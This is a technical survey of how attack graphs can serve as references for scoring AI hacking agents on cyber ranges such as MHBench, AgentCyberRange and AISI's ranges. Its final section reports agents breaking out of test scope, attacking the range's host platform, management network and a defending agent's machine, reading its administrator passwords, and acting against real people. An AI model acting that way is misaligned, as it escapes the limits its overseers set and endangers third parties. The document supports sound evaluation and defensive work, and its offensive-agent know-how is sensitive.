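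Of these graphs, 76.9% contained at least one invented element, such as a made-up flaw identifier, a protocol that doesn't exist or a network detail missing from the car's description. The graphs averaged 1.74 invented elements each. The share affected ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95.0% for Qwen3-Coder. Newer models have surpassed all eight models, so the percentages may be out of date.

These percentages are the share of graphs with at least one error, not the share of elements that are wrong, so a large graph with one invented identifier counts the same as a small one that is mostly invented. An invented identifier may also be attached to a step that works, whereas an invented connection between two components makes the step false.

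Pi and colleagues also report an average of 9.81 out of 20 for the precision of the models' knowledge. Each graph starts with 10 points, gains points for accurate details and loses points for invented ones, so 9.81 means only that gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that about half of what the models wrote had no direct source.

One of the eight models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also judged the graphs. To check for bias, the team had two other models rescore half of the graphs. The judges' scores agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.84, but the check covered only the overall scores, not the count of invented elements.

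The models were best at describing the start and end of an attack. Their descriptions were at least partly valid in 95% of cases for getting into the car and 98.8% for affecting how it drives, but only 15% for running code inside the car's systems. General knowledge of cars is enough to guess that an attacker might get in by radio and end up at the brakes, but the steps in between depend on the particular car's software.

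The level of detail in the reference also affects the score. The BMW reference mostly names general parts, such as a USB interface and a central gateway, and the models' graphs averaged 66.4 out of 100 for feasibility. The Jeep reference names particular files and commands, and the average was 33.9. With only four cars, other differences could contribute, but an accuracy figure can mislead readers who don't know how specific the correct answer had to be.

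### Facts, rules and detail

An error of fact is a false or missing statement about one network, such as an unreported flaw. An error in a rule is a wrong or missing statement about how attacks work, and it affects every network the rule applies to. An error of detail occurs when the description omits a distinction that determines whether an attack works.

*Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) cites an example of the last kind from Kaynar's earlier work. Graph generators can create unrealistic routes if they consider only which hosts can reach each other and simplify the relationships between applications. On the three-server network, a firewall might let the web server reach the database server on one port while the flawed service listens on another. A graph that records only that the web server can reach the database server then contains an attack that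 the firewall blocks, even though every fact in the graph is true and the rule is reasonable for those facts.

A state graph can represent lost sessions and crashed services, but if it uses the same facts and rules as a logical graph, it omits the same unreported flaws and contains the same wrong privileges.

On a test range, the builder chose the software, wrote the firewall rules and planted the flaws, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a scanner. This removes some errors and leaves others:

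| Error | If the builder supplies the facts |
|---|---|
| A scanner misses a flaw, or reports one that isn't there | disappears for the flaws the builder planted |
| Software mistranslates a scanner's report | disappears if the builder writes the facts in the graph program's own terms |
| A language model invents a machine or connection | disappears if a program derives the graph from the builder's list |
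| A rule grants the wrong privilege | remains, unless the rule takes the privilege from a fact |
| No rule covers a type of attack | remains |
| A rule lacks a precondition | remains |
| The description leaves out a distinction that matters | remains until both the facts and the rules include it |

In the 2015 test, adding the missed flaws raised recall from 15% to 32.5%, but 27 of the 40 compromised machines were still marked as safe. This suggests that better input data alone would only partly fix the predictions. The proportions may be quite different elsewhere, since this was one experiment with one scanner and one set of rules.

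The wrong privilege could come from a wrong fact or a wrong rule, depending on the program. MulVAL's rule for network services takes the account from an input fact, so a builder who knows that a service runs as root can enter that. If a program's rule instead gives the attacker an ordinary account after every remote exploit, the builder has to change the rule, because entering the correct fact will have no effect.

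Missing rules are harder to notice. Tayouri and colleagues describe writing rules for every attacker behaviour in MITRE's catalogue as a grand challenge, and a complete list of facts about a network doesn't supply the missing rules. A builder can write rules for the attacks the range is supposed to allow, but an agent that gets in another way will still appear to have done something impossible.

The builder's facts can also be incomplete or wrong, because they record what the builder meant to create rather than what is running when the agent attacks. A builder who installs an old version of a web server for one flaw also gets its other flaws, and researchers may discover more after the range is finished. A set-up script may fail unnoticed, so that a flaw on the builder's list is missing from the machine.

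## What do current test ranges for AI agents use as a reference?

Test range builders could generate an attack graph from their own list of machines, vulnerabilities and firewall rules, but few use one to score agents. Most check whether the agent gained access to a particular host or file, or how far it got along an attack chain they had planned.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight company-like networks for agents to spread through and a separate set of flawed websites. Singer and colleagues tested their agent, Incalmo, on MHBench. Irregular's private benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, recreates attacks from real incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and a harder range described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Tests on live networks are much larger. *Comparing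 AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues) tested agents and human experts on a university network.

| Range | Size | What the score depends on | Does another route earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RangeFactory | about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible hosts | three hidden objectives, in order | not if it skips one of the three hosts |
| AgentCyberRange networks | 15–23 hosts each | a marker file on each host taken | yes, if it leads to a host that counts |
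| MHBench | 22–50 hosts each | critical data or hosts obtained | yes |
| CyScenarioBench | no host count given | an attack tree | yes, if the tree has a branch for it |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | progress along the steps | doubtful for steps off the list |
| Zero Energy | a more secure company network | breaking into the network | yes, since nobody planted a route |
| University network | about 8,000 hosts | vulnerabilities found | yes |

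Only CyScenarioBench scores a run against a structure with branches. MHBench has reference solutions based on an attack-graph model, but uses them to explain why agents failed, not to calculate the main scores.

### Scores that ignore the route

In AgentCyberRange, an agent proves that it has taken a host by writing a file there. A file in a temporary directory proves user privileges, and a file in a directory that only root can write to proves root privileges. A program periodically checks the hosts for these files. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the agent got in, so an unexpected attack counts as much as the planned one.

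An attack probably counts only if it hits the right host, though. The eight networks have 156 hosts, of which 43 belong to a planned attack chain and 113 are decoys or supporting machines. The published success rates all fit a total of about 41 scored items (31.71%, for example, is 13 out of 41), so the decoys apparently don't count. An agent that broke into a decoy through an unnoticed flaw would gain nothing unless the decoy helped it reach a scored item.

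The score is also monotonic (it never goes down), because a host counts as taken once the checking program has seen the file. But an agent can lose access it has gained, since some of these networks restart hosts during the test, run antivirus software that removes the attacker's programs, or include a simulated defender who reacts to noisy behaviour. The score is fine for counting the hosts an agent ever took, but it doesn't show what the agent could still do an hour later.

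The website tasks, which cover 110 known flaws in 15 web applications, have a stricter rule. An exploit must have a real effect, such as reading a secret value from the database, and the address the agent attacked must match the one in the reference. Comparing addresses lets the checking program tell apart two flaws of the same type, but a working attack on an unlisted address gets no credit. Agents found such flaws, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows. People had to confirm these finds by hand and report them separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may undercount partial progress and valid alternative routes.

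MHBench uses three measures, each based on five runs per network:

- **Success** is 1 if the agent obtained at least one critical asset (a key host or data file) in at least one run, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reliability** is the number of runs in which it obtained at least one.
- **Total acquisition** is |*G*₁ ∪ … ∪ *G*₅| / |*C*|, where *C* is the set of critical assets and *Gₜ* contains those the agent obtained in run *t*.

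One MHBench network has 48 databases to steal from and imitates the network that attackers broke into at the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. An agent that gets into one database in one run and fails completely in the other four has a success of 1 and a total acquisition of 2.1%. Because total acquisition combines the runs, an agent could also reach 100% without taking more than ten databases in any run.

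None of these measures shows how much of an agent's work was wasted. On RangeFactory's smallest networks, with about seven visible hosts, Kimi-K3 finished the chain in 60.8% of runs and typically made 104 tool calls. On the largest, with about 50, it succeeded in 50.2% of runs and typically made 177 calls. It had to take the same three hosts in both cases, so the extra calls presumably went to background machines, but we can't confirm that from the score. Liu and colleagues also saw agents waste many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, but don't report how many.

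### Chains and trees

RangeFactory generates a small attack graph for each range. Its nodes are the three vulnerable hosts, and its edges record what each compromise provides for the next one. Jiang and colleagues use this graph to build the range, but they score agents by the hidden objectives. An agent should not be able to skip a host, because each layer of the network opens only after the agent has a foothold in the previous one. If an agent did skip one, it would break the sequence that the partial scores depend on.

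The Last Ones is a longer chain, with 32 steps. According to AISI, experts build its ranges as sequences of attacks, and the ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Counting completed steps works well as long as the agent follows the sequence. But if an agent goes directly from step 10 to step 20 by a route the builders missed, it has carried out 11 steps and is in the same position as an agent that has carried out 20. An evaluator could report either number. Counting the steps left avoids the ambiguity, because both agents have 12 left, but the evaluator needs to know that the shortcut leads to the same position.

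CyScenarioBench uses attack trees, which allow for branches. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of achieving it below, each broken down into smaller steps. Irregular bases its trees on real incidents and labels the nodes with the abilities and conditions each step requires. It then tests models on a single step, on one branch, and on a full attack with several possible routes. It measures success, how far a model's decisions depart from the best ones, and how often the model attempts an impossible move.

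Those two measures rely heavily on the tree being complete. If a branch is missing, a model that finds it appears to have attempted something impossible, and Irregular doesn't explain how it treats routes outside the tree. Trees are also awkward for attacks whose branches share a step, because the step has to be repeated under each branch and adding up the costs can then count it twice.

The benchmark has simulated employees who respond to attempts to trick them. This removes one kind of false edge, because an attack that needs somebody to open a file can work on the range.

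### The reference solutions in MHBench

A generator produced 30 of MHBench's 40 networks. It creates two to four subnets with 7 to 15 hosts each, makes one subnet reachable from outside, and connects the subnets at random. It then picks 30% of the hosts on the internal subnets as goals, plots a route from the attacker to each goal, and adds a security flaw or a readable password for every step. A program then checks that each goal has a valid route.

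The routes the generator planted are therefore known, but there may be others. Connections between subnets allow all traffic in both directions, so a flaw planted for an attack from one host may also be exploitable from a dozen more. Building a complete reference graph would require deriving every route from the planted flaws and the connections.

The other ten networks are hand-designed, with layouts taken from published attacks and earlier research. Singer and colleagues based their ten reference solutions on a graph of states and actions much like the 2002 state graph. In their version, an attack succeeds only if its path (*s*₀, …, *sₙ*) visits every state in the goal set *S*_g, so *S*_g ⊆ {*s*₀, …, *sₙ*}, whereas in the 2002 definition reaching any one success state is enough.

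The definition of a state is less clear than it appears from the notation. The example given, "gained access to web server", is a single fact. But on the Equifax-inspired network, the attacker returns to the same web server to reach each database, so one path can visit all 48 goals only if the states also record what the attacker already has. A graph of such states would be far too large to write by hand. Singer and colleagues also say that most of their networks have only one successful attack path. If the order of the databases mattered, the Equifax-inspired network alone would have 48! (about 10⁶¹) paths, so they must be treating different orders as the same path. In practice, the reference is closer to a list of required tasks than to a full state graph.

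To compare an agent's log with the reference, they divide each action into commands. A command is a function from a host, a program name and a set of parameters to an output. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Store the output of every command in the reference solution.
2. Search the outputs of the agent's commands for matching keywords. A match means that the agent achieved the task.
3. Mark a task as irrelevant if its program name and host don't appear in any reference command. Check by hand that it isn't part of a different valid solution.
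4. Of the remaining tasks, mark those with the right parameters and no syntax errors as correctly carried out.

Step 2 covered all ten networks, and the best existing agent set-up achieved between 1% and 30% of the tasks. Steps 3 and 4 need much more manual work, so the team carried them out on only two networks, the Equifax-inspired one and a chain of 25 hosts. The agent did best on these two. The finding that 47–90% of tasks were irrelevant therefore comes from two networks with quite simple routes, and the share could differ on other networks.

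The rule in step 3 can miss wasted actions and can wrongly count useful ones as irrelevant. If an agent scans the right host twenty times with the right program, the rule counts none of the scans as irrelevant, although nineteen were useless. If an agent uses a different scanning program, the reviewer has to notice that it does the same job. However, the reference includes the scans needed to find each flaw, which MulVAL's rules mostly leave out, so the method doesn't penalize an agent for scanning.

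Task counts also depend on how finely one divides the attack. The paper reports that a successful attack takes between 5 and 104 tasks across MHBench, but elsewhere it gives 246 for the Equifax-inspired network. Presumably the two figures use different definitions of a task. An evaluator who reports progress as a share of tasks needs to choose one definition first.

### How agents have improved since 2025

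The original MHBench results are now out of date. In 2025, the best existing set-up had Claude Sonnet 4 type commands directly, and it obtained a critical asset in 3 of the 40 networks. The same model succeeded in 37 with Incalmo, which lets the model choose high-level tasks and leaves the commands to ordinary software.

By mid-2026, models could make progress on multi-host networks with general-purpose coding tools. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% on the network tasks when it knew only the address of the entry point, and 46.3% when it also had the network layout and details of the flaws. The other five systems averaged between 5.7% and 15.0% without hints. Hints made a bigger difference on RangeFactory, where Kimi-K3's success rate rose from 15.4% with only an address and a goal to 55.7% when the task named the services and their flaws.

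Results on AISI's ranges changed even faster. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On December 1, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. All three had their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50.

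Once agents succeed 100% of the time, their success rates can't be used to compare them or to tell whether next year's model has improved. They may still differ in efficiency, because one agent may take three times as many steps as another to reach the same goal. A reference that measures the route therefore becomes more useful as agents get stronger.

A hand-made reference is also harder to write for Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. The models broke in along paths that its builders had not placed there, so nobody could have prepared a solution or a list of milestones by hand in advance. An evaluator could now make a graph from the working routes in the logs, but it would contain only what these two models found.

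According to Thesis9, a set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A graph based on the builders' design would have described a slightly different network from the one the model attacked.

### Simulators

Simulators avoid that problem because they have no real machines. In NASim (Network Attack Simulator) and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a program stores the hosts, flaws and connections as data. An agent picks from a fixed set of actions, such as scanning a subnet or exploiting a particular flaw, and the program updates the data according to its rules.

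The rules of a simulated range determine everything that can happen in it, so a state graph generated from them is exact. Every edge works, and no route is missing. If an exploit can fail at random, the graph is still exact as long as it has an edge for each possible outcome. An evaluator can look up an agent's position in the graph at any moment without interpreting a log.

A logical graph of CyberBattleSim is exact only if the simulator's rules are monotonic, meaning that an attacker never loses access once gained. The simulator can include a defender who wipes and reinstalls compromised machines, which breaks this condition. A state graph does not get any smaller by being exact.

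In a simulator, however, an agent can do only what the programmer allowed for. The models that solved Zero Energy found their own way in, and the website tests revealed a flaw that nobody knew about, but a simulator has no unplanned routes or unknown flaws to find. A language model's usual skills, such as writing an exploit or working out why a command failed, are also no use when it picks its actions from a menu. A simulator is a good place to test a scoring method because the right answers are available, but a high score there is weak evidence that an agent can attack real software.

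### When the agent has its own attack graph

Incalmo gives the language model an attack graph that it can query for possible paths to a target. One component records the hosts, services and flaws found so far. Another uses that record to compute which hosts the agent could attack next and by what route.

Scoring becomes circular if the evaluator's reference comes from the same source as the graph the agent consults. Suppose both graphs of the three-server network lack the route through the file server. An agent that follows its graph compromises the web server and then the database, and its relevance score is 100% because both steps match the reference. A second agent, working without a graph, compromises the file server and then the database. It also reaches the goal in two steps, but its relevance score is 0% because neither step is in the reference.

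False edges have a similar effect. If both graphs contain an attack that can't work, an agent that spends an hour trying it gets credit for a relevant task. The score then measures how closely the agent's actions match the graph, and it would stay just as high if the graph became less accurate.

MHBench mostly avoids this, since its main measures count the data and hosts that the agent actually obtained. Incalmo's graph also contains only what the agent has discovered, so it doesn't reveal the solution. However, Singer and colleagues calculate these measures from logs that include the states reached according to Incalmo's own graph component. Checking the target machines directly, as AgentCyberRange does, would be more reliable.

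An evaluator who measures outcomes can fairly test whether the graph helps. Without the two components, the language models succeeded on one to five fewer of ten networks, depending on the model. But models that had a graph didn't always use it. In many runs, the model obtained one asset and stopped without querying the remaining paths.

Incalmo failed on three networks, each of which required scans from both outside and inside the network. The system didn't seem to account for a scan giving different results from different places. Singer and colleagues suggest adding network segments and access rules to the graph component. If the reference had the same gap, it would show the goals on these networks as unreachable, and the agent would appear to have done everything possible.

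An evaluator can reduce the risk by building the reference graph from the range builder's facts and letting the agent build its own graph from its scans. But if both graphs use MulVAL's rules, they still share any wrong privilege or missing type of attack in those rules.

Incalmo finds its paths by brute-force search, which Singer and colleagues consider fast enough for networks with hundreds of nodes. That speed probably depends more on the networks than on the method. A program can try every route when there are few to each goal, but the number of routes can explode even on a network of 50 hosts, as it does on the layered range.

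### Range sizes and graph limits

MHBench's hand-designed networks differ enormously in the size of their state graphs. The following counts assume one step per host and record only which hosts the attacker has taken:

| Network | Hosts | Layout | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer chain | 25 | each host has the login for the next | 26 |
| Dumbbell A | 30 | 15 web servers, each with the login for its own database | 14,348,907 |
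| 4-layer star | 25 | every host open to attack from the start | 33,554,432 |
| Equifax-inspired | 50 | one of two web servers has the logins for 48 databases | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The chain and the star have the same number of hosts, but the star has over a million times as many states. At the storage Li and Hale needed per edge, Dumbbell A would need about 34 GB and the star about 100 GB, which a large server could handle. The Equifax-inspired network would be too large for such a server. So would a second version of the star, in which the attacker has to get root on each host after breaking in, because it has 3²⁵ states, or about 850 billion.

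AgentCyberRange's networks are small enough for either a state-based or a logical attack graph if only the planned hosts have flaws. A chain has at most six hosts, which allows no more than 64 combinations of compromised hosts, or 729 if user and root privileges are counted separately. If the attacker could take all 23 hosts of the largest network from the start, with one step each, there would be 8.4 million states, slightly more than Li and Hale generated. RangeFactory's chains need four states, whether the network has seven visible hosts or fifty.

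These small counts assume that decoys and background machines are harmless. Each one that has a usable flaw can double the number of states, and the builders may not find out until an agent exploits it. A state graph that is easily manageable when the range opens could become too large after a few such discoveries.

A logical graph of a network this size fits easily in memory. Even the university network in the study by Lin and colleagues, with about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets, would produce a graph of at most about 128 million nodes if each host had one flaw. At MulVAL's quadratic rate, that would take about 64 GB of memory. Identifying the software and flaws on all 8,000 hosts would be much harder than storing the graph.

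## How can range builders check a graph against the running network?

A short program can export a range's configuration files, account lists and firewall rules as facts for a reference graph, but these facts describe the range as its builders planned it. Builders can find out where the running network differs by carrying out exploit steps on it and recording the results.

### What exported facts get wrong

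A range may contain things that its records leave out. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson took their reference data from the records of Crate, a test range at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Those records omitted two accounts that Windows creates automatically. The omission made little difference to a count of accounts, but an attack graph built from such records would lack any route through an unlisted account that accepts logins.

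Software also changes after its flaws have been catalogued. Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, the documentation for a program that scores agents' findings, comes with lists of known flaws in three web applications. Two of them have since changed. One gained a payments module and a new API, and its main file grew from about 1,700 lines to 2,500. The latest versions may contain unlisted flaws, so Ethiack tells users which older version to install. On a range, builders can save an image of every machine, export the facts from those images, and restore the images before each run. Holm and Helgeson restored all their machines this way and checked that each was in the expected state.

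A rule can misstate what a step needs or provides even when the step works. Jiang and colleagues audited 150 of their ranges, all with a working attack, and found eight where the recorded requirements or gains did not match what they observed. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a similar problem in a collection of 88 types of test scenario for AI agents. After an audit, Wan withdrew seven and narrowed the descriptions of five others. Three of the withdrawn scenarios lacked the login protocol, command shell or file access that they were supposed to involve. Wan inspected only these twelve by hand. The other 76 had an automated check, so they may contain more errors of this kind.

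Wan runs four checks on each scenario: normal use works, the reference attack works, an attack that should fail does fail, and the reference attack stops working once the flaw is switched off. The last two are especially useful for checking a graph. If an attack fails when it lacks one precondition, that shows the precondition is real, and switching off the flaw shows whether the step depends on the flaw the graph attaches to it. Wan warns that passing all four checks doesn't prove that a scenario works the way its description claims.

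### AEGIS on a network of 46 hosts

AEGIS, the system by Tung and colleagues that adds an exploit to its graph only after trying it, applies such checks to a whole network. They used it to prepare attacks for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise in Singapore. The network had 30 Windows desktops, 11 servers and five network appliances in four zones. At the level of the graph, the process was as follows:

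1. Scripts with administrator access list the software and open ports on every host. Each host also scans every other, which for 46 hosts means 2,070 ordered pairs. The result is a map of which machine can reach which port on which other machine.
2. Language models search public sources for flaws in that software and for published exploits. They also suggest weak settings and ways to trick a user.
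3. An agent tries each exploit in isolation, from an attacking machine in the same zone as the target, so that a firewall between zones can't cause a failure. To prove success, the agent has to create a file in a place that requires the privilege in question. A separate program looks for the file through the virtual-machine software, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report.
4. A search program combines the confirmed exploits into longer attacks and carries them out on the real network, at 10–20 minutes per action.

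The file check would catch a wrong privilege after a remote exploit, the mistake behind most of MulVAL's errors in the 2015 test. If the agent can create a file that only an administrator could create, the builder can enter administrator privilege in the graph, whatever the flaw database lists.

*A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense* (Baiardi and Sammartino, 2025) checks simulated steps against a model. This takes fewer resources than testing on the running network and doesn't disturb real machines. But if the model gives an exploit the wrong privilege, the check won't catch it, because the simulated exploit has the same wrong effect.

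The search in step 4 is a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising sequence of moves and updates its estimates from the results. Such searches usually rely on thousands of quick simulated attempts, but here each attempt takes 10–20 minutes, so only 72 to 144 fit in a day. AEGIS therefore starts with estimates from the graph. Each exploit has a confidence score *p* between 0 and 1, and the value of using it is 0.9 × *p* × the value of the best position it leads to. If the goal is worth 1, a three-step route with scores of 0.9 is worth (0.9 × 0.9)³ = 0.53, and a two-step route with scores of 0.8 is worth (0.9 × 0.8)² = 0.52, so the two routes start with almost equal estimates.

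The searches typically went two to four actions deep, and the operators often stopped a search once it had produced an attack they liked. Step 4 therefore tests a few complete routes. The evidence for all the other edges comes from the isolated test and the port scan.

### A state model in which nothing is lost

AEGIS describes an attack by the shells (command-line sessions) the attacker holds. Let *H* be the set of hosts. The set of possible shells is

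Ω = *H* × {privileged, unprivileged},

which has 92 members for 46 hosts. A state *s* ⊆ Ω is the set of shells held at one moment. Each exploit lists the shells and connections it requires and the shells it provides. If it succeeds, the new state is

*s* ∪ result,

where "result" is the set of shells it provides. If it fails, *s* stays the same. No action ever removes a shell, so the model is monotonic although its nodes are states. There are 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷, possible sets of shells, but AEGIS creates a state only when an attack reaches it.

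Real sessions on this network were less stable than the graph assumes. In a trial that Tung and colleagues ran before building AEGIS, sessions failed eight times for an existing agent, OpenHands. Each time, it repeated the exploit and went straight back to exploring, and it never reached a second host. AEGIS handles this outside the model, with a fixed routine that replaces a fragile shell with a more stable one. This makes the model more accurate for attacks by AEGIS, but another agent may skip the precaution and lose access that the graph treats as permanent.

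The same trial showed why a version mismatch is a poor reason to leave out an edge. Another existing agent, Cochise, rejected an exploit without trying it because the version didn't match, though the exploit might have worked. A program that builds a graph by comparing version numbers would omit the edge for the same reason.

### What AEGIS missed and what it found

The two AEGIS scenarios in the exercise compromised three and four hosts, while two scenarios by human experts compromised 11 and 28. The experts' attacks first gained control of the system that manages accounts and settings across the Windows machines, then spread to many machines at once. AEGIS compromises hosts one at a time and relies largely on published flaws with published exploits. One of the human scenarios used no published flaws, so a graph built only from published flaws would omit all of that scenario's exploit steps.

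The host counts suggest what a builder would have to add to a graph by hand, such as stolen logins that work on many machines and central management tools that an intruder can use to attack the network. They don't measure how complete the AEGIS graph was, because it was built to produce a few good training attacks.

Preparing the exercise with AEGIS also revealed open ports, default passwords and permissive firewall rules that nobody had intended. A graph built from the network's plans would have omitted any attack route that used them.

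### What it costs to test 50 hosts

Suppose a range has 50 hosts that can all reach one another, and each host has one flaw. Suppose also that a test takes 10 minutes, the low end for AEGIS. Testing every flaw from every other host takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 tests, or about 17 days of continuous running. Testing each flaw only once takes 500 minutes, a little over 8 hours. Separate port scans can show which hosts can reach each other, and these can run from all the hosts at the same time.

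| Hosts | Ordered pairs | Testing every pair | Testing each flaw once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 15 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 50 | 2,450 | 17 days | 8.3 hours |
| 200 | 39,800 | 276 days | 33 hours |

A test can crash a service or leave a session open, so the builder should restore the machines before the next test. If restoring them takes five minutes, all the times in the table rise by half. Builders can save time by testing on several copies of the range in parallel. Holm and Helgeson ran four copies, which would cut 17 days to just over four days.

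Firewalls reduce the number of edges, which may make it practical to test them all. The layered range described earlier, with ten layers of five hosts, has 230 edges, which would take 38 hours to test individually. Running all 1,953,125 ten-step routes to its goal one after another would take about 370 years, but 25 well-chosen runs can cover every edge, because there are 25 edges between each pair of neighbouring layers and each run can use a different one. Those runs total 250 steps and would take about 42 hours. In each run, every step after the first starts from a host the attacker has just taken, a condition that isolated tests can't reproduce.

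### What the shortcut assumes

Testing each flaw once is enough only if an exploit that works from one host also works from every other host that can reach the same port. The exploit can fail from another host for the same reasons that many of the chains built by Jiang and colleagues failed, such as a missing tool on the source host or a blocked connection back to the attacker. A database might also answer a port scan from anywhere but accept logins only from certain addresses. AEGIS avoids some false edges by recording the shells each exploit requires and the direction of the connection it needs.

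Jiang and colleagues confirmed every exploit in isolation, then compared ways of joining three of them into one attack. When they matched only what each exploit needs with what the previous ones provide, 43.5% of the attacks worked from start to finish. When they also used the practical requirements recorded during the isolated tests, 60% worked. The other 40% failed or never got as far as an attack, so good records make isolated tests a safer shortcut but don't replace tests of whole routes.

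Checking that the range is running properly isn't enough either. Of the 200 candidates in the 60% group, 190 had all their machines and services working, but the full attack succeeded in only 120. A builder who checked only the machines and services would have accepted 70 ranges in which the full attack had not succeeded. Building a candidate and attacking it once took 16.2 minutes on average, so all 1,840 candidates in the full project would take about three weeks if run one at a time.

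A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Of the 120 working attacks, 31 succeeded only after a second agent diagnosed what went wrong and the first agent tried again. Extra time without a diagnosis turned only 14 failures into successes. Builders should therefore mark an edge as unconfirmed after a failure and delete it only when they know the cause, such as a firewall rule that blocks the attack.

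When an open network has too many edges to test, builders can test a random sample to put an upper bound on the share that are false. If 5% of the edges didn't work, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones all worked would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A builder who tests 59 random edges without a failure can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are false. This takes about ten hours. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, or about 50 hours. Sampling can't identify which of the untested edges are false, so edges on the shortest routes to the goal are worth testing separately.

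### Automated attackers as a check for missing routes

An automated attacker that works without the graph can find routes that the graph lacks. Holm and Helgeson ran four such programs on a range of 56 machines, in 283 six-hour tests. Each test began with access to one machine. On average, Lore compromised 53 of the other 55 and Caldera compromised four, while Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit compromised none.

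Suppose a graph of this range marked 40 of the 55 machines as open to attack. Lore's result would prove that the graph had missed at least 13 others. With only Deep Exploit as a check, the builder would have learned nothing about missing routes and might have suspected that the graph marked too many machines as open. Deep Exploit made about 2,000 failed attempts to exploit servers and never chose an exploit that would have worked, so its failure was stronger evidence of the program's limits than of the range's security.

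Caldera took over other machines only when it started with administrator rights on all the Windows workstations, whereas Lore did about equally well from all four starting points. Holm and Helgeson's institute developed Lore, and they acknowledge that the range resembled others Lore had encountered, so Lore might do worse elsewhere.

Lore obtained passwords, or scrambled versions of them, for 106 of 134 accounts. An exported account list shows which accounts exist and where they work, but not how easily an intruder could get their passwords. Runs like these can therefore supply facts that a builder's records lack, even when those records are correct.

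Language-model agents can also find routes the builder didn't plan, as they did on AISI's Zero Energy range. A builder can run a strong agent several times before settling on a graph, and add any new steps that work. It is better to use different models from those being evaluated, because a graph completed from one model's runs will include the routes that model tends to find.

Range builders can also have two attackers work separately and compare their results to estimate roughly how many exploit steps both missed. Suppose one finds 30 working steps, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first attacker found 75% of the second one's steps. If it also found 75% of all working steps, the total is 40. Together the two found 36, so they missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both attackers overlook the same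 difficult steps, which is likely when they use the same collection of exploits.

### Updating the reference from agents' findings

Agents will continue to find new flaws after the range opens. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Ethiack's program, therefore proposes that evaluators keep updating their list of known flaws. A language model checks each flaw an agent reports against the list, and each listed flaw earns credit at most once. Experts periodically review unmatched reports. When a report describes a real flaw, they add that flaw to the list, and the program rescores earlier runs.

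Their lists contain 108 flaws in the three web applications. One of the applications had 20 flaws worth reporting, although the benchmark it came from normally scores an agent only on whether it finds one hidden piece of text.

Rescoring the earlier runs can change which agent scores higher. Suppose the list has 16 flaws. Agent A finds 12 of them and three real flaws that aren't listed, while agent B finds 13 of the 16 and nothing else. At first B has the higher recall, 81% to A's 75%, and A's three extra flaws count as false reports. After the experts add those three to the list, A has found 15 of 19 flaws (79%) and B has found 13 (68%).

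The updated list still favours agents that evaluators have already tested, because it grows only when those agents find something new. Matching also adds some error, though Conde and colleagues found that their chosen model misjudged only about one of 50 reports that experts had classified.

An attack graph takes more work to update than a list of flaws because each new edge needs preconditions and effects as well as a description of the flaw. The evaluator can find the preconditions by removing one suspected condition at a time and repeating the step to see whether it still works, as in Wan's check that an attack fails when it should.

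### Scoring a step that is not in the graph

When a log contains a step that seems to have worked but has no edge in the graph, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Check whether the agent stayed within the range and the rules of the test.
2. Check on the target machine that the step had the effect the agent reported.
3. Restore the range to its state just before the step and repeat it, more than once if necessary.
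4. Find out whether the graph lacked a fact or a rule, or whether the builders made a mistake in setting up the range.
5. Add the step to the graph with its preconditions and effects.
6. Recalculate the distances to the goal and score every run on that version of the range again.

The rules come first because an agent can get closer to its goal by breaking them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an attacking agent that, when blocked from its intended targets, went after the platform hosting the range, the management network and the defending agent's machine. It also read the defending agent's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the monitoring system and the machines it managed. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents took sustained action against real people in one of the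 institute's cyber tests. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. An evaluator should report such steps as incidents and give no credit for them, even if they shorten the path to the goal.

Until someone has reviewed the steps that have no edge in the graph, the evaluator can give a range of scores. Suppose an agent took 40 attack steps, of which 30 match useful edges, six clearly achieved nothing, and four have no edge but seem to have worked. Between 75% and 85% of its steps were useful. Counting the four as irrelevant would present the lowest possible figure, 75%, as certain.

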